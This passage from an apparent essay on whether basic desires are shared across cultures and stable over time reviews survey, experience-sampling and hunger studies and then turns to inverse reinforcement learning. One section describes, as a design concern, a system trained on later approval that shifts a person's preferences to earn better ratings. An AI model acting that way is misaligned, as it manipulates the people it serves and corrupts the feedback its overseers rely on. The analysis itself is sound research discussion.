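- Same intercepts: people with equally strong desires give the same answers in each country, so researchers can also compare averages.

The second condition matters because unequal loadings can make cultures appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a questionnaire about satisfied needs has the same intercepts and loadings as before, and each extra unit of real satisfaction adds 0.3 to well-being in both countries. In X, one unit of satisfaction raises the answer by one point, so a researcher will find that well-being rises by 0.3 per point. In Y, one unit raises the answer by only 0.6 points, so the researcher will find a rise of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 per point. People in Y will seem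 to benefit more from having the need met.

If the loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, comparisons with well-being will be correct, but averages can still mislead. If the loading is 1 in both countries and the intercept in Y is 1, a desire of 4.5 in Y gets a score of 5.5, higher than the 5.0 for the stronger desire in X.

To test for equal loadings, researchers fit the model twice, once allowing the loadings to differ between countries and once forcing them to be the same. If the second version fits much worse, the loadings are not equal. Chen and colleagues did this in the first of their two studies, with 324 Chinese and 359 Belgian students. Forcing the loadings to be equal worsened the fit by 23.26, slightly less than the roughly 25.0 needed for a significant difference, so the loadings narrowly passed the test. The researchers let the intercepts differ, so the test does not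 justify comparing averages between the countries. The Belgians' higher average score for satisfied autonomy, 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.56 for the Chinese, therefore does not show that they had more autonomy.

### Whether the same needs matter everywhere

Chen and colleagues were more interested in whether satisfying a need correlates with well-being equally strongly in different cultures. Many psychologists expected it would not. Some hold that people learn their needs from their culture and benefit mainly from getting what they have learned to value. On this view, autonomy should matter more to Americans, whose culture prizes independence, than to people in East Asia.

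A 1999 study by Oishi and others supported this. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that satisfaction with oneself and one's autonomy predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries. Other international studies, including one by Tay and Diener in 2011, linked satisfaction of the three needs to well-being in many countries. Chen and colleagues object that Tay and Diener did not take their measures directly from self-determination theory, examine whether the measures were equivalent across countries, or compare how strong the link was in different cultures. Tay and Diener's results therefore support the claim that these needs matter in many places, but don't show that they matter equally.

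In the first study, the students answered three items about each need and rated how important each was to them. Chen and colleagues measured well-being by self-esteem and the absence of depressive symptoms. When they analyzed all three needs together, autonomy and competence each predicted well-being, with coefficients of 0.36 and 0.41. Relatedness did not add significantly to the prediction (0.04), although students who felt closer to others had higher self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms. The results did not differ significantly between China and Belgium.

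The study has some weaknesses. The three Chinese items about autonomy had a reliability of 0.47, below the common minimum of 0.7, so they hardly formed a scale. The Belgian students were almost all women studying psychology at university, whereas the Chinese students were in high school and about half were male, so the groups differed in more than culture.

The second study was better designed. It used the new item pool and included 1,051 university students: 298 from the American Midwest, 309 from Beijing, 200 from Flanders and 244 from Lima. The four countries differ widely on a common measure of individualism, on which the United States scores 91, Belgium 75, China 20 and Peru 16. Chen and colleagues took account of family income and of how satisfied the students were with their health and finances. This time, satisfaction of each of the three needs contributed separately to well-being,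 and frustration of each contributed separately to ill-being. The strength of these links was equivalent in all four countries. Deci and Ryan are among the paper's fifteen authors, so this was not an independent test of their theory, but the results could have contradicted it.

Chen and colleagues say that much of the disagreement between this result and the earlier finding about individualistic countries comes from confusing autonomy with independence. People in a collectivist society may feel autonomous when they follow the advice of someone important to them, while people in an individualistic society may feel autonomous when they make up their own minds. Studies of teenagers in Belgium, China and Greece support the distinction. They found that whether teenagers decided things independently of their parents was separable from whether they acted willingly. In related research, acting willingly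 was linked to well-being more strongly and consistently than deciding independently was.

This answer is reasonable, but it means that a young person in Lima and one in Flanders may satisfy the same need in opposite ways. A system given only the information that both want autonomy could not determine whether to offer each of them more choices or put them in touch with their grandparents.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people benefit more from having a need met if they value or want it more, and found no such effect in either study. They mention earlier research showing that people who avoid close relationships, and tend to regard them as unimportant, still benefit from feeling close to others. At first sight this favours Scanlon's view of friendship, though Harsanyi could again suspect that such people lack information.

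The test is also weaker than it appears. In the first study, students in both countries rated the importance of each need between 3.93 and 4.68 out of 5 on average, so most valued all three. Chen and colleagues were mainly comparing students who valued a need highly with students who valued it a little less, and few did not care about it. Unreliable ratings make an effect of importance even harder to detect, and the Chinese students' ratings of autonomy's importance had a reliability of only 0.41.

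The second study asked about wanting more satisfaction of a need, but people may want more of something because they have too little of it, as Chen and colleagues note, citing earlier work. Someone who says they badly want friends may simply be lonely, rather than giving friendship an unusually high priority. A system that learned priorities from such statements would confuse what people lack with what they care about most.

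### Social motives in 42 countries

Pick and colleagues collected data from more countries and asked more directly what people want. They surveyed 15,915 people in 42 countries, in one wave from 2016 to 2019 and another in 2020. Nineteen countries took part in both waves. Participants rated the 66 items from 1 to 7. The first-wave averages below show some similarities and differences.

| Motive | Senegal | Spain | Japan | United States |
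|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for family | 6.39 | 6.15 | 5.34 | 5.21 |
| Belonging to a group | 5.53 | 5.35 | 4.46 | 4.63 |
| Protection from others | 5.48 | 4.37 | 4.55 | 4.46 |
| Avoiding disease | 5.05 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 4.05 |
| Status | 5.81 | 3.76 | 4.06 | 4.37 |
| Independence from friends and groups | 3.04 | 3.45 | 4.54 | 4.88 |
| Finding a partner | 3.37 | 3.21 | 4.18 | 3.27 |

Care for family comes first in all four countries. Among the eight scales meant for everyone (people without partners or children skipped the other three), it has the highest average in all 32 countries of the first wave. It also comes first in 28 of the 29 countries in the second wave, the exception being Sweden, where belonging to a group scored 5.06 and care for family 4.84. This is probably the most impressive regularity in the data, though Harsanyi's claim doesn't require it, since he expected people to share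 desires but not to rank them alike.

The rest of the order varies. Status is second in Senegal and fifth of the seven motives shown in Spain. Independence is last in Senegal but second in the United States. When Pick and colleagues grouped countries by their overall profiles, the United States was grouped with several Latin American countries, South Korea was close to Canada, and Senegal and Uganda were in a group with Italy, Spain, Thailand and China. Countries therefore don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western or rich and poor.

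Most of the variation is among individuals within countries. The published averages for the first wave imply that, with each country weighted equally, differences between countries account for roughly 6 percent of the variation in care for family and 15 percent for status. So people in different countries seem to agree more about family than about status, which gives some support to Harsanyi's choice to include children and parenthood but not status.

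All this depends on whether answers from different countries are comparable. Pick and colleagues used published scales and had native speakers translate them, but they don't report a test of measurement invariance. The high Senegalese averages might mean that people in Senegal have stronger motives or that they agree more readily with statements on questionnaires. Readiness to agree probably isn't the full explanation, because it should also have raised their score for independence, which was low. But smaller distortions are still possible, and they could matter because many of the differences between countries are small.

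Even family's top place is not entirely secure. One of the family items, "Caring for family members is important to me", is easy to agree with. An item about finding a partner asks whether people spend a lot of time thinking about ways to meet one, and someone who wants a partner very much could still disagree. The two scales have no common unit, just as work and family had none in Ana's choice between jobs, so part of the shared order may reflect how easy the statements are to accept. Still, people in nearly every country respond to these statements in a similar order.

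### Priorities between and within countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is about priorities more than desires. Its Global Preference Survey measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, willingness to return favours, willingness to punish unfairness, and trust. Patience, for example, is how people weigh present benefits against future ones, and altruism is how they weigh their own interests against other people's. Trust differs from the others because it is at least partly a belief.

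The survey covers over 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90 percent of the world's population. Gallup, a polling company, collected the data in 2012 from a representative sample of usually about 1,000 people in each country. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum in twelve months, then raised or lowered the later sum depending on the answer. Five such questions place each person at one of 32 levels of patience. The researchers scaled the sums to each country's median household income so that they would not be extremely large for people in poor countries.

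Falk and colleagues chose their survey questions through experiments rather than factor analysis. They had people make choices for real money and kept the questions that best predicted those choices. They then tried the questions out in 22 countries. A question about punishing unfair behaviour confused some people because it did not specify who had been treated unfairly, so the researchers split it into one question about unfairness to oneself and another about unfairness to others.

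On each of the six measures, 78 to 83 percent of the 2,850 possible pairs of countries differ significantly. People in the United States, Canada and Australia are on average 0.73 standard deviations more patient than the world average, while people in South America are 0.21 less patient. Sub-Saharan Africans are the most willing to take risks and have the lowest trust.

But most of the variation is within countries. Differences between countries account for 13.5 percent of the variation in patience, 12.3 in altruism, 12.0 in returning favours, 9.0 in risk taking, 8.2 in trust and 7.0 in punishing unfairness.

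These two results are compatible because the samples are large. With 1,000 people from each of two countries, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to be statistically significant, but a difference that small is of very little help in predicting how any two individuals differ. Suppose a system has to guess how patient someone is. If it guesses the world average, its typical error is one standard deviation. If it guesses the average for the person's country, its error falls to the square root of 1 − 0.135, or 0.93 standard deviations, which is about 7 percent smaller.

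This probably understates the role of countries. People answer surveys carelessly or change their minds, and this noise mostly averages out over 1,000 people, so it adds to the variation within countries but adds little to the variation between them. If half of the individual variation in patience were noise, the country's share of the real variation would be 27 percent, twice the published figure. Even then, most of the variation would be between people in the same country.

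Differences in translation or in how people use scales might instead make countries look more different than they are. However, patient people are more likely to save, people who take risks are more likely to be self-employed, and altruistic people are more likely to donate, and these links point the same way in almost all countries. This suggests that the survey's questions measure something similar in each place, although a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in Peru as in Pakistan.

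Falk and colleagues also compared their results with older surveys. The World Values Survey has a question about whether thrift is an especially important quality for children to learn, which sounds like a measure of patience. Across 60 countries, the answers have a correlation of just 0.09 with the new measure of patience. Answers to a question adapted from Schwartz's survey, about whether adventure and taking risks are important, have a correlation of 0.32 with the new measure of risk-taking across 47 countries. A question about doing something for the good of society has a correlation of only 0.20 with altruism, which is not significant. On another measure, long-term orientation, countries in Asia and Eastern Europe score as considerably more patient than they do in the Global Preference Survey.

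Researchers need to specify which kind of patience they mean before asking whether two cultures are equally patient. Teaching a child to save money, waiting a year for a larger payment and persisting at a task are different things, and a culture may encourage one without the others. The same is presumably true of "knowledge" and "security".

### The people who were not asked

Most of these studies provide little evidence about the very poor or about small-scale societies, such as foragers and herders. In their larger study, Chen and colleagues surveyed only students at urban universities in four countries, none of them in Africa. The students' backgrounds varied, but they had all spent many years at school and lived in large cities, so the study could not have detected whether they share desires that their grandparents in a village would not recognise.

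Pick and colleagues used convenience samples, which included university students, people from the community and paid online workers. They aimed for 200 people per country but got as few as 67 in Serbia. Only four of the countries, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda, are in Africa. The average age was 24 in the first wave and 29 in the second. Young people with internet access may be more alike across countries than their neighbours are, and may differ from those neighbours in their interest in status or in finding a partner.

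Falk and colleagues did much better, since each of their samples represents a whole country and includes people who never attended university. Their 76 countries include 11 in sub-Saharan Africa. But a people that makes up 0.1% of a country's population would contribute about one person to a sample of 1,000. Earlier research on economic preferences did include small-scale societies, but it used small, selected groups. A claim about human nature needs evidence from both national populations and small-scale societies, because farmers, city dwellers and office workers are most of humanity now but a recent and unusual part of human history.

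These gaps affect Harsanyi's desires unevenly. We hardly need a survey to establish that people across cultures want enough food and a safe place to live. The desire for "jobs suitable to their personal abilities" is harder to generalize, because choosing among jobs makes little sense in a society where nearly everyone forages or farms. If the desire were restated as a wish to do what one is good at, it might hold in such societies too, though whether it would still count as the same desire depends on how we use the label.

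### How far "much the same" survives

Harsanyi can always protect his claim by using broader labels. "Security" covers having savings, owning a weapon, living near one's family and keeping away from sick people. Suppose there are only three ways of wanting security, each wanted by 60 percent of people independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, want at least one of them, so nearly everyone wants "security" although only 60 percent want any specific form of it. With six ways, the share who want at least one would rise above 99 percent. With three ways, about one in six pairs of people who both want "security" have no specific wish in common.

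A designer who learned from a survey that everyone wants security might build a system that protects people's savings but leaves many of them unsatisfied. Almost everyone would want security in some sense, but the designer could not tell from that word alone what to provide.

Factor analysis offers some protection here. The three wishes in the example are unconnected, so the analysis would not group them under a single factor, and a psychologist who had started with "security" would have to drop or divide that category. If people who want savings also tend to want the other two, in one country after another, we have better reason to treat security as one desire. The first condition of measurement invariance therefore matters to Harsanyi's claim. A broad label is more than a convenient phrase if, in every culture, the wishes it covers tend to occur together and satisfying the desire is associated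 with well-being.

By this standard, the three needs of self-determination theory have the best support. In the four countries Chen and colleagues studied, the items measured equivalent things, and each need had a similar relation to well-being. The seven social motives were surveyed much more widely, but no test of equivalence was reported. None of these surveys provides much direct evidence either way on beauty, moral consistency or worthwhile accomplishment, which are on Harsanyi's list.

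The surveys also fit the differences in intensity and priorities that Harsanyi allowed for. In the raw averages, countries differ in the strength of most social motives, but without the missing test it is impossible to say by how much. In the Global Preference Survey, most differences in priorities are between people in the same country. Giving a system a profile of each national culture would therefore miss most of these differences. Designers who want to allow for them will have to learn about individuals, whose answers may also change from one year or situation to the next.

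Some broad desires can therefore fairly be called "much the same" among the people whom psychologists usually survey, especially the desire to look after one's family and the needs for autonomy, relatedness and competence. It is a plausible guess that the same holds for the rest of Harsanyi's list and the rest of humanity. This is probably enough for a starting assumption that a system can revise as it learns about a person. But the list is not well enough established for the system to conclude that it has misread someone who appears not to want one of its entries.

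## Testing whether desires and priorities hold across situations and over time

In most of the surveys behind lists of basic desires, each person answered only once. The results can't show whether someone who puts work ahead of family in March will still do so in June, or whether a hungry person would give the same answers after eating. Both matter for a system that acts for people over months or years.

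Suppose Ben used to phone a friend every evening and has stopped. He may no longer want friends, which would be a change in what he desires. He may want them as much as before but currently put a deadline first, which would be a change in his priorities. Or he may now see the friend at a gym, in which case only his preferred means has changed.

Ben's phone records look the same in all three cases, so someone has to vary his circumstances to tell them apart. If he turns down company even when he would give up nothing by accepting, he has probably lost the desire. If he accepts on free evenings and declines on busy ones, he still has the desire but ranks something else above it. If he is happy to meet but not to talk on the phone, he has changed his means of getting company. Harsanyi's claim that people share basic desires concerns only the first of these changes. He expected priorities and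 means to differ between people, and they could just as easily differ from day to day in the same person.

### What matters to people from hour to hour

Psychologists can follow these shifts by experience sampling, which means questioning the same people many times in daily life. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) contacted 374 participants seven times a day for seven days. Each time, participants described what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine of Schwartz's values had been to them while doing it. The researchers call these ratings value states and distinguish them from value traits, which are what a person considers important in general.

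The researchers then picked out the acts that participants had linked most strongly to a value. When people watched television, 49 percent of these strong links were to pleasure. When they prepared for school, 43 percent were to achievement, and when they travelled by car, bus, train or plane, 44 percent were to personal safety.

Someone who thinks about safety on the bus and pleasure on the sofa still wants the same things in both places. Skimina and colleagues explain that a person who values kindness highly is especially sensitive to occasions that call for it, but does not act kindly on every occasion. A low momentary rating is therefore poor evidence that a desire is missing. Perhaps nothing in the last quarter of an hour brought the desire to mind, just as nothing had ever brought to mind de Font-Reaulx's wish for a scorpion-free bedroom.

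The ratings are more informative about priorities. An earlier paper by the same group, *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, used 13,873 acts from 374 participants and found that the order of importance people gave to values in the moment differed substantially from the order they gave in general. It suggests that the situation matters more than the general order. A system that asked Ana for her general priorities and applied them to every hour of her day would often be wrong about what she cared about at the time, though it might still be right about what she would want on the whole. The paper also separated acts people had chosen from acts they had not, and only the chosen acts reproduced Schwartz's pattern of compatible and competing values. A learner should therefore probably give less weight to what people do because they have to.

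The same activity can serve different desires. Participants linked exercise to achievement (20 percent of the strong links), gaining an advantage (18 percent), pleasure (15 percent) and safety (13 percent), which Skimina and colleagues take to include staying healthy. If it rains, a record of someone's runs isn't enough for a system to determine whether to suggest an exercise bike, an indoor race or a film.

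Some of this variation comes from how people interpret the questions. The researchers meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to measure the desire for power over money and resources, but it accounted for 49 percent of the strong links for sleeping and 28 percent of those for eating. Participants apparently took it to mean anything that did them good. Helping a stranger was the value most often linked to working, perhaps because people read it partly as doing what was expected of them. When people interpret the same item differently in different situations, their ratings can change even though their priorities have not. This is the same problem of measurement invariance that arises between countries, but here it occurs within one person.

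Larger events can shift priorities for longer. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how well various descriptions fitted them, both in their usual lives and during the pandemic. The average for conservation, Schwartz's group of values concerned with security, conformity and tradition, was 50.6 for usual life and 61.0 for the pandemic, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The average for self-transcendence, or concern for others and the wider world, hardly changed, from 81.1 to 82.3. But over a hundred people who gave the first set of ratings did not give the second, and the rest were reporting how they thought they differed from their usual selves, rather than being measured before and after.

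People's values also shift in predictable ways as they grow older, according to research in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* that Setionago describes in *How your personal values change as you age* (2026). A system can anticipate these shifts, so they are easier for it to handle than the effects of a pandemic.

### Choosing before and during hunger

Hunger is a convenient test because it comes and goes within hours and researchers can control it. In a deprivation study, they keep food from some participants and compare their choices with those of people who have eaten. *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010) gave hungry and satiated people a series of choices between two snacks. The snacks differed in portion size, whether the person liked them, and whether they came immediately or after a long delay. Researchers can use this design to estimate how much each feature matters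 to people when they are hungry and when they are satiated, and so measure priorities like Ana's weights for work and family.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) studied people choosing for a later time, when they might be in a different state. They asked employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to be delivered in a week. Apples and bananas were the healthy options, and chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts the unhealthy ones. Read and van Leeuwen approached people either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and told them at which of these times the snack would arrive. A week later, they returned and let everyone choose again. Each of the four combinations of asking time and delivery time had 50 people.

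| State when choosing ahead | State at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Of those who had chosen fruit, switched at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 27 of 50 | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 22 of 50 | 69% |
| Full | Full | 13 of 50 | 62% |

People made some allowance for how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. Among those who chose after lunch, 27 wanted an unhealthy snack for a hungry afternoon and 13 wanted one for after lunch. But people's hunger when asked also affected their choice, although it had no bearing on how hungry they would be in a week. Of the people who expected to be full at delivery, 22 chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when asked, compared with 13 if they were not. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap between a person's present and future selves.

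Other experiments they describe found similar gaps. People who had not yet tried a quiz were more likely to choose a chocolate bar over the answers than people it had already made curious. People who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. A system that asks comfortable people what they would accept if they were in pain should therefore not rely much on their answers.

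The switching at delivery needs a different explanation. Across the four groups, about 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, and only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. This happened even when people were in the same state both times and could tell what they would want by consulting their present appetite. Read and van Leeuwen explain it with a model in which any benefit that is not immediate counts for only a fraction β of its value. In their example, β is 0.5. A virtuous option yields 25 at once and 200 later, and a tempting one yields 100 at once and 100 later. At the moment of eating, the temptation wins:

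25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, against 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

A week ahead, both benefits lie in the future and the order reverses:

0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5, against 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

The two choices conflict, but they follow from the same β and the same benefits. A system that learned this rule could predict both choices correctly and still have no basis for deciding whether to bring the fruit people planned to eat or the chocolate they have an appetite for. The people presumably all know that apples are healthier, so the conflict doesn't come from ignorance.

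The study used time of day as a proxy for hunger, so some of the difference could reflect what people usually eat in the afternoon. The participants may also have seen a free snack as a treat. Still, their desires for pleasure and for health seem to have been present throughout, and which one took priority depended on the time of day and how soon they would eat.

### Preferences that depend on the question

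Hunger can change how a person answers a question, but so can the wording of the question itself. *Constructive Alignment* cites a well-known finding by Kahneman and Tversky that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical, as with 90 percent surviving and 10 percent dying.

The patients want to live under both descriptions, so their basic desire is the same, and their priorities might be too. Their judgement of the treatment as a means to that end changes, even though the treatment is the same. Harsanyi would presumably say that an informed preference must concern the outcome, however it is described, so each patient should have just one. But neither description is mistaken. If a patient accepts the treatment under one and refuses it under the other, more facts about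 the treatment may not reveal which answer reflects what they really prefer.

*Constructive Alignment* lists other effects of this type. People's preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or name a price for them. Choosing can also raise someone's opinion of what they picked and lower their opinion of what they turned down, particularly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A company that asks someone to compare two chatbot answers may therefore create a small preference as well as record one. This is harmless if the person returns to indifference a minute later, but not if the system treats the person's choice as a lasting preference and keeps acting on it.

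### How habits turn into desires

To explain how people acquire lasting preferences, Harsanyi divides preferences into reasoned ones, which rest on deliberation, and unreasoned ones, which rest on psychological drives. People are born with some drives and acquire others through what psychologists call the Law of Effect. The drive to act a certain way in similar situations gets stronger if doing so brings satisfaction and weaker if it brings frustration. Most of this learning is unconscious, and Harsanyi thinks most of it benefits us.

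Harsanyi describes someone who had a bad teacher and, many years later, dislikes a stranger with a similar face or accent. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation, the spread of a learned response to situations that resemble the original one. The person may never discover where the dislike came from. A system that learned their preferences from their behaviour would predict the dislike accurately and keep them away from people with that accent, even though nobody has any reason to satisfy that preference.

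Even sound learning from experience covers only the options a person has tried. A habitual coffee drinker knows that coffee is satisfying, but he has never compared it with most other morning drinks. Harsanyi points out that this usually matters little, and that settled habits save us from deliberating over every breakfast. It matters more if a system handles choices about careers or medical treatment in the same way.

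Transmutation, the process by which the engineering student came to love mathematics for itself, makes it harder to distinguish means from desires over time. Harsanyi thinks the same process can give money-making or keeping fit more importance than they deserve, so that they displace things the person would value more if properly informed. A system that observed only the later behaviour could not tell the two cases apart, because the student and the obsessive money-maker would both appear to be pursuing what they love.

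### Acting for someone who will change

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, gives an example in which a person's condition affects her priorities. A woman cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, and her utility is

*w* log *c* + (1 − *w*) log *e*.

Comfort is addictive, so the weight *w* she gives it is her current units of comfort divided by 100. She compares a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, (60, 40), with one that has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, (40, 60). If she now has 60 units of comfort, *w* is 0.6. Using natural logarithms, (60, 40) scores 3.93 and (40, 60) scores 3.85, so she prefers the more comfortable life. If she now has 40 units, *w* is 0.4, the scores are reversed, and she prefers the more exciting life.

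A system that observed her only at 60 would infer a weight of 0.6 and keep recommending comfort after her circumstances had changed and she no longer wanted it. Observing her in both conditions and averaging would not help, because an average weight of 0.5 makes the two lives equal, while she prefers one of them in each condition. The system has to learn how *w* depends on her comfort to predict her preference in either condition.

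The formula still can't determine which life is better for her overall. We could let each life set its own weight, using 0.6 to score (60, 40) and 0.4 to score (40, 60), and both would then score 3.93. But dividing the whole formula by *w* only changes the units, so it leaves her preferences at any given moment the same. When each life again sets its own weight, the new formula gives the comfortable life 6.55 and the exciting life 9.83, even though nothing about the woman has changed. Broome concludes that neither formula measures how well off she is. Her comfort affects her preferences as well as being one of the things she has preferences about, and the formula describes only what she prefers at a given level of comfort.

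Harsanyi avoids such comparisons by counting only present preferences. He defines a person's utility as how well their life, as it is now and as they can reasonably expect it to become, satisfies their present informed preferences. He adopted this definition partly to answer the philosopher Richard Brandt, who had argued that theories based on desires face problems because desires change.

Ana is choosing between two jobs. She gives work a weight of 0.7, so job A scores 6.5 for her and job B 5.2. Suppose she must stay for ten years in whichever job she takes, and that after two years her weight on work will predictably fall to 0.4. Job A will then score only 5.0 and job B 6.4. If only her present weights count, she should take A, even though she will prefer B for the last eight years.

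Harsanyi has a partial reply. An informed preference takes account of relevant facts, including the fact that Ana's priorities will change. Harsanyi expects young Peter, for example, to ask whether his interest in history will last. If Ana cares enough now about being content later, her informed preference may well be for B. But if she knows exactly what is coming and doesn't care, Harsanyi's definition favours A today and B when applied again in three years. The definition includes no rule for weighing these two results against each other.

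Adding up Ana's scores over the ten years would give 53 for A and 61.6 for B, but this runs into Broome's problem. If we divide all her later scores by ten, they still represent her later preferences correctly, but A now wins by 17 to about 15.5. To justify one total over the other, someone must decide how much a point of satisfaction for the later Ana is worth compared with a point for the present Ana, much as if they were comparing two different people.

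### Systems that change the preferences they learn

Counting only present preferences has an advantage when the system itself changes Ana. A system that gets credit for satisfying whatever she wants at the end can succeed by making her want something easy, but one that has to satisfy what she wants now gains nothing by changing her unless she already wants to be changed.

*Constructive Alignment* describes a formal model of this problem by Carroll and colleagues (2024). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function is part of the state, so an action can change it too. Under this model, existing training methods favour a person's preferences at different times. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when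 they demonstrated what they wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours the preferences they have when they judge the result, after interacting with the system. Recommender systems that aim for engagement favour their immediate preferences.

Suppose that the woman in Broome's example has 60 units of comfort and that excitement is easier to provide. A system trained on her earlier choices will keep her comfortable, but one trained on her later approval could reduce her comfort to 40 and wait for her weights to adjust. Without ever deceiving her, it would then get a good rating for the exciting life she now prefers.

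Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have. The move from (60, 40) to (40, 60) fails because the woman with a weight of 0.6 prefers (60, 40). A move to (66, 44) passes because it gives her more of both. But doing nothing always passes, and few real choices offer more of everything, as Ana's choice of jobs showed. According to *Constructive Alignment*, the rule would often recommend inaction.

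Its own proposal accepts that systems will influence people and tries to limit how. The system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to constraints. One constraint, inner coherence, limits the conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. The amount of conflict at each time *t*, D<sub>t</sub>, is added up over the whole period, perhaps with distant conflict discounted, and the total must stay below a tolerance ε. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went when they look back with the preferences they have at the end.

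Neither constraint is enough alone. Jack smokes and wants to quit, and a system could reduce that conflict either by helping him stop smoking or by persuading him to stop worrying about it. The woman in Broome's example will endorse the exciting life if she ends up at 40 and the comfortable life if she ends up at 60, so her endorsement at the end can't show whether the system should have moved her. The proposal's other requirements, limits on manipulation and beliefs that fit the evidence, would have to exclude the bad cases. They might rule out a system that lied to Jack about lung cancer, but it is less clear how they would rule out one that made his evenings with a cigarette more pleasant.

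*Constructive Alignment* cites experiments which show that digital platforms can influence people, though they mostly measured something other than basic desires. In one, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, which shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people randomly chosen to leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections read less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The paper also cites evidence that recommender systems lead users to consume more similar things over time without making them more satisfied. This looks like a change in means, since people still want entertainment but get it from a narrower range of sources. None of this establishes that a platform has given people a new basic desire or removed an old one. However, changing people's priorities would be enough to do harm, and is presumably much easier, since even several hours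 without food can change them.

### Whether basic desires stay fixed

Basic desires seem steadier than preferences. The office workers in Amsterdam changed their snacks, but probably none of them stopped caring about health or pleasure. The pandemic made security more important to people who already cared about it. This fits Harsanyi's view that basic desires come from a common human nature.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because these studies were not designed to detect the loss of a desire. Researchers asked people to rate the importance of each value on a fixed list, or had them choose between snacks. Someone who no longer wanted friends would give friendship a low rating, much as someone who had just been busy would. A better test would follow the same people for years and regularly offer them each good on the list without making them give up any of the others, as with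 Ben and his free evenings.

If basic desires are as steady as they seem, a system can keep the same list of them while it learns how the weight a person gives each one changes with hunger, delay, danger and age. It can also treat the loss of a desire as a warning sign. For example, if a man who has spent a year with an AI companion no longer wants human friends, even when they are easy to see, the companion's developers should investigate, however satisfied he says he is. But this check would miss the problem if the companion had only taught him to give friendship a slightly lower priority each month, because he would still want everything on the list.

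## Inferring what people want from what they do

A system needs steady evidence to keep up with someone's changing priorities, and the person's actions are the most plentiful kind. People choose routes, meals and films far more often than they fill in questionnaires. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for inferring what a person wants from such choices.

### From choices to a reward function

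Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in a 2000 paper as the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward function to act on. They also thought a reward function often describes a person much more briefly than a list of what the person does in every situation. Economists had been solving a very similar problem since the 1980s, and the two fields now use nearly the same mathematics.

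The program starts with a description of the situations a person can be in, the actions available in each, and where each action leads. It also needs a record of the person's choices and an assumption about how well the person chooses. Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Real behaviour is noisier than that, so most later methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula, called softmax, is

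probability of action *a* = exp(*Q*(*a*)/σ) / sum of exp(*Q*/σ) over all available actions.

Here *Q*(*a*) is the total value of the action, including its later consequences, and σ measures how noisily the person chooses. The person nearly always takes the best option when σ is near zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large.

Suppose Ana can walk to work along the main road in 20 minutes or by the canal in 25, and takes the canal on eight days out of ten. Let *c* be the number of extra minutes she would walk to go by the canal. The canal route's advantage over the road is then *c* − 5, and the formula fits her behaviour if (*c* − 5)/σ = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If σ is one minute, *c* is 6.4 minutes. If σ is five minutes, *c* is 11.9 minutes.

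These estimates fit the ten days equally well, but if repairs add another five minutes to the canal path, the first predicts that Ana will take it on about 3 percent of days and the second predicts 60 percent. So the answer depends heavily on how carefully we assume she chooses, though in this case we could check that assumption by watching her during the repairs.

For longer sequences of decisions, the program starts with a guess at how much the person cares about each feature, such as minutes, hills and scenery, and works out how a softmax chooser with those weights would behave. If the simulated walker sees less of the canal than Ana does, the program raises the weight on scenery and repeats the simulation until the two match.

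Inferring preferences from behavior works well for route choices. Rawat and Rust describe a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths it had not seen. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But drivers mostly know the roads and where they want to go. The method works less well for people who are mistaken about the facts or bad at getting what they want.

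### The same choice from different beliefs

de Font-Reaulx imagines a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. One way to decide is to use a Bayesian theory of mind, a model that gives each combination of beliefs and desires a probability and updates it as evidence comes in.

Suppose half of all shoppers want tuna and 2 percent of those, or 1 percent of all shoppers, pick up anchovies by mistake. If another 1 percent want anchovies and find them, a man who picks up anchovies is as likely to have made a mistake as not. If 20 percent wanted anchovies instead, the odds would be 20 to 1 that he meant to take them. His action is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the system believed beforehand about what shoppers want.

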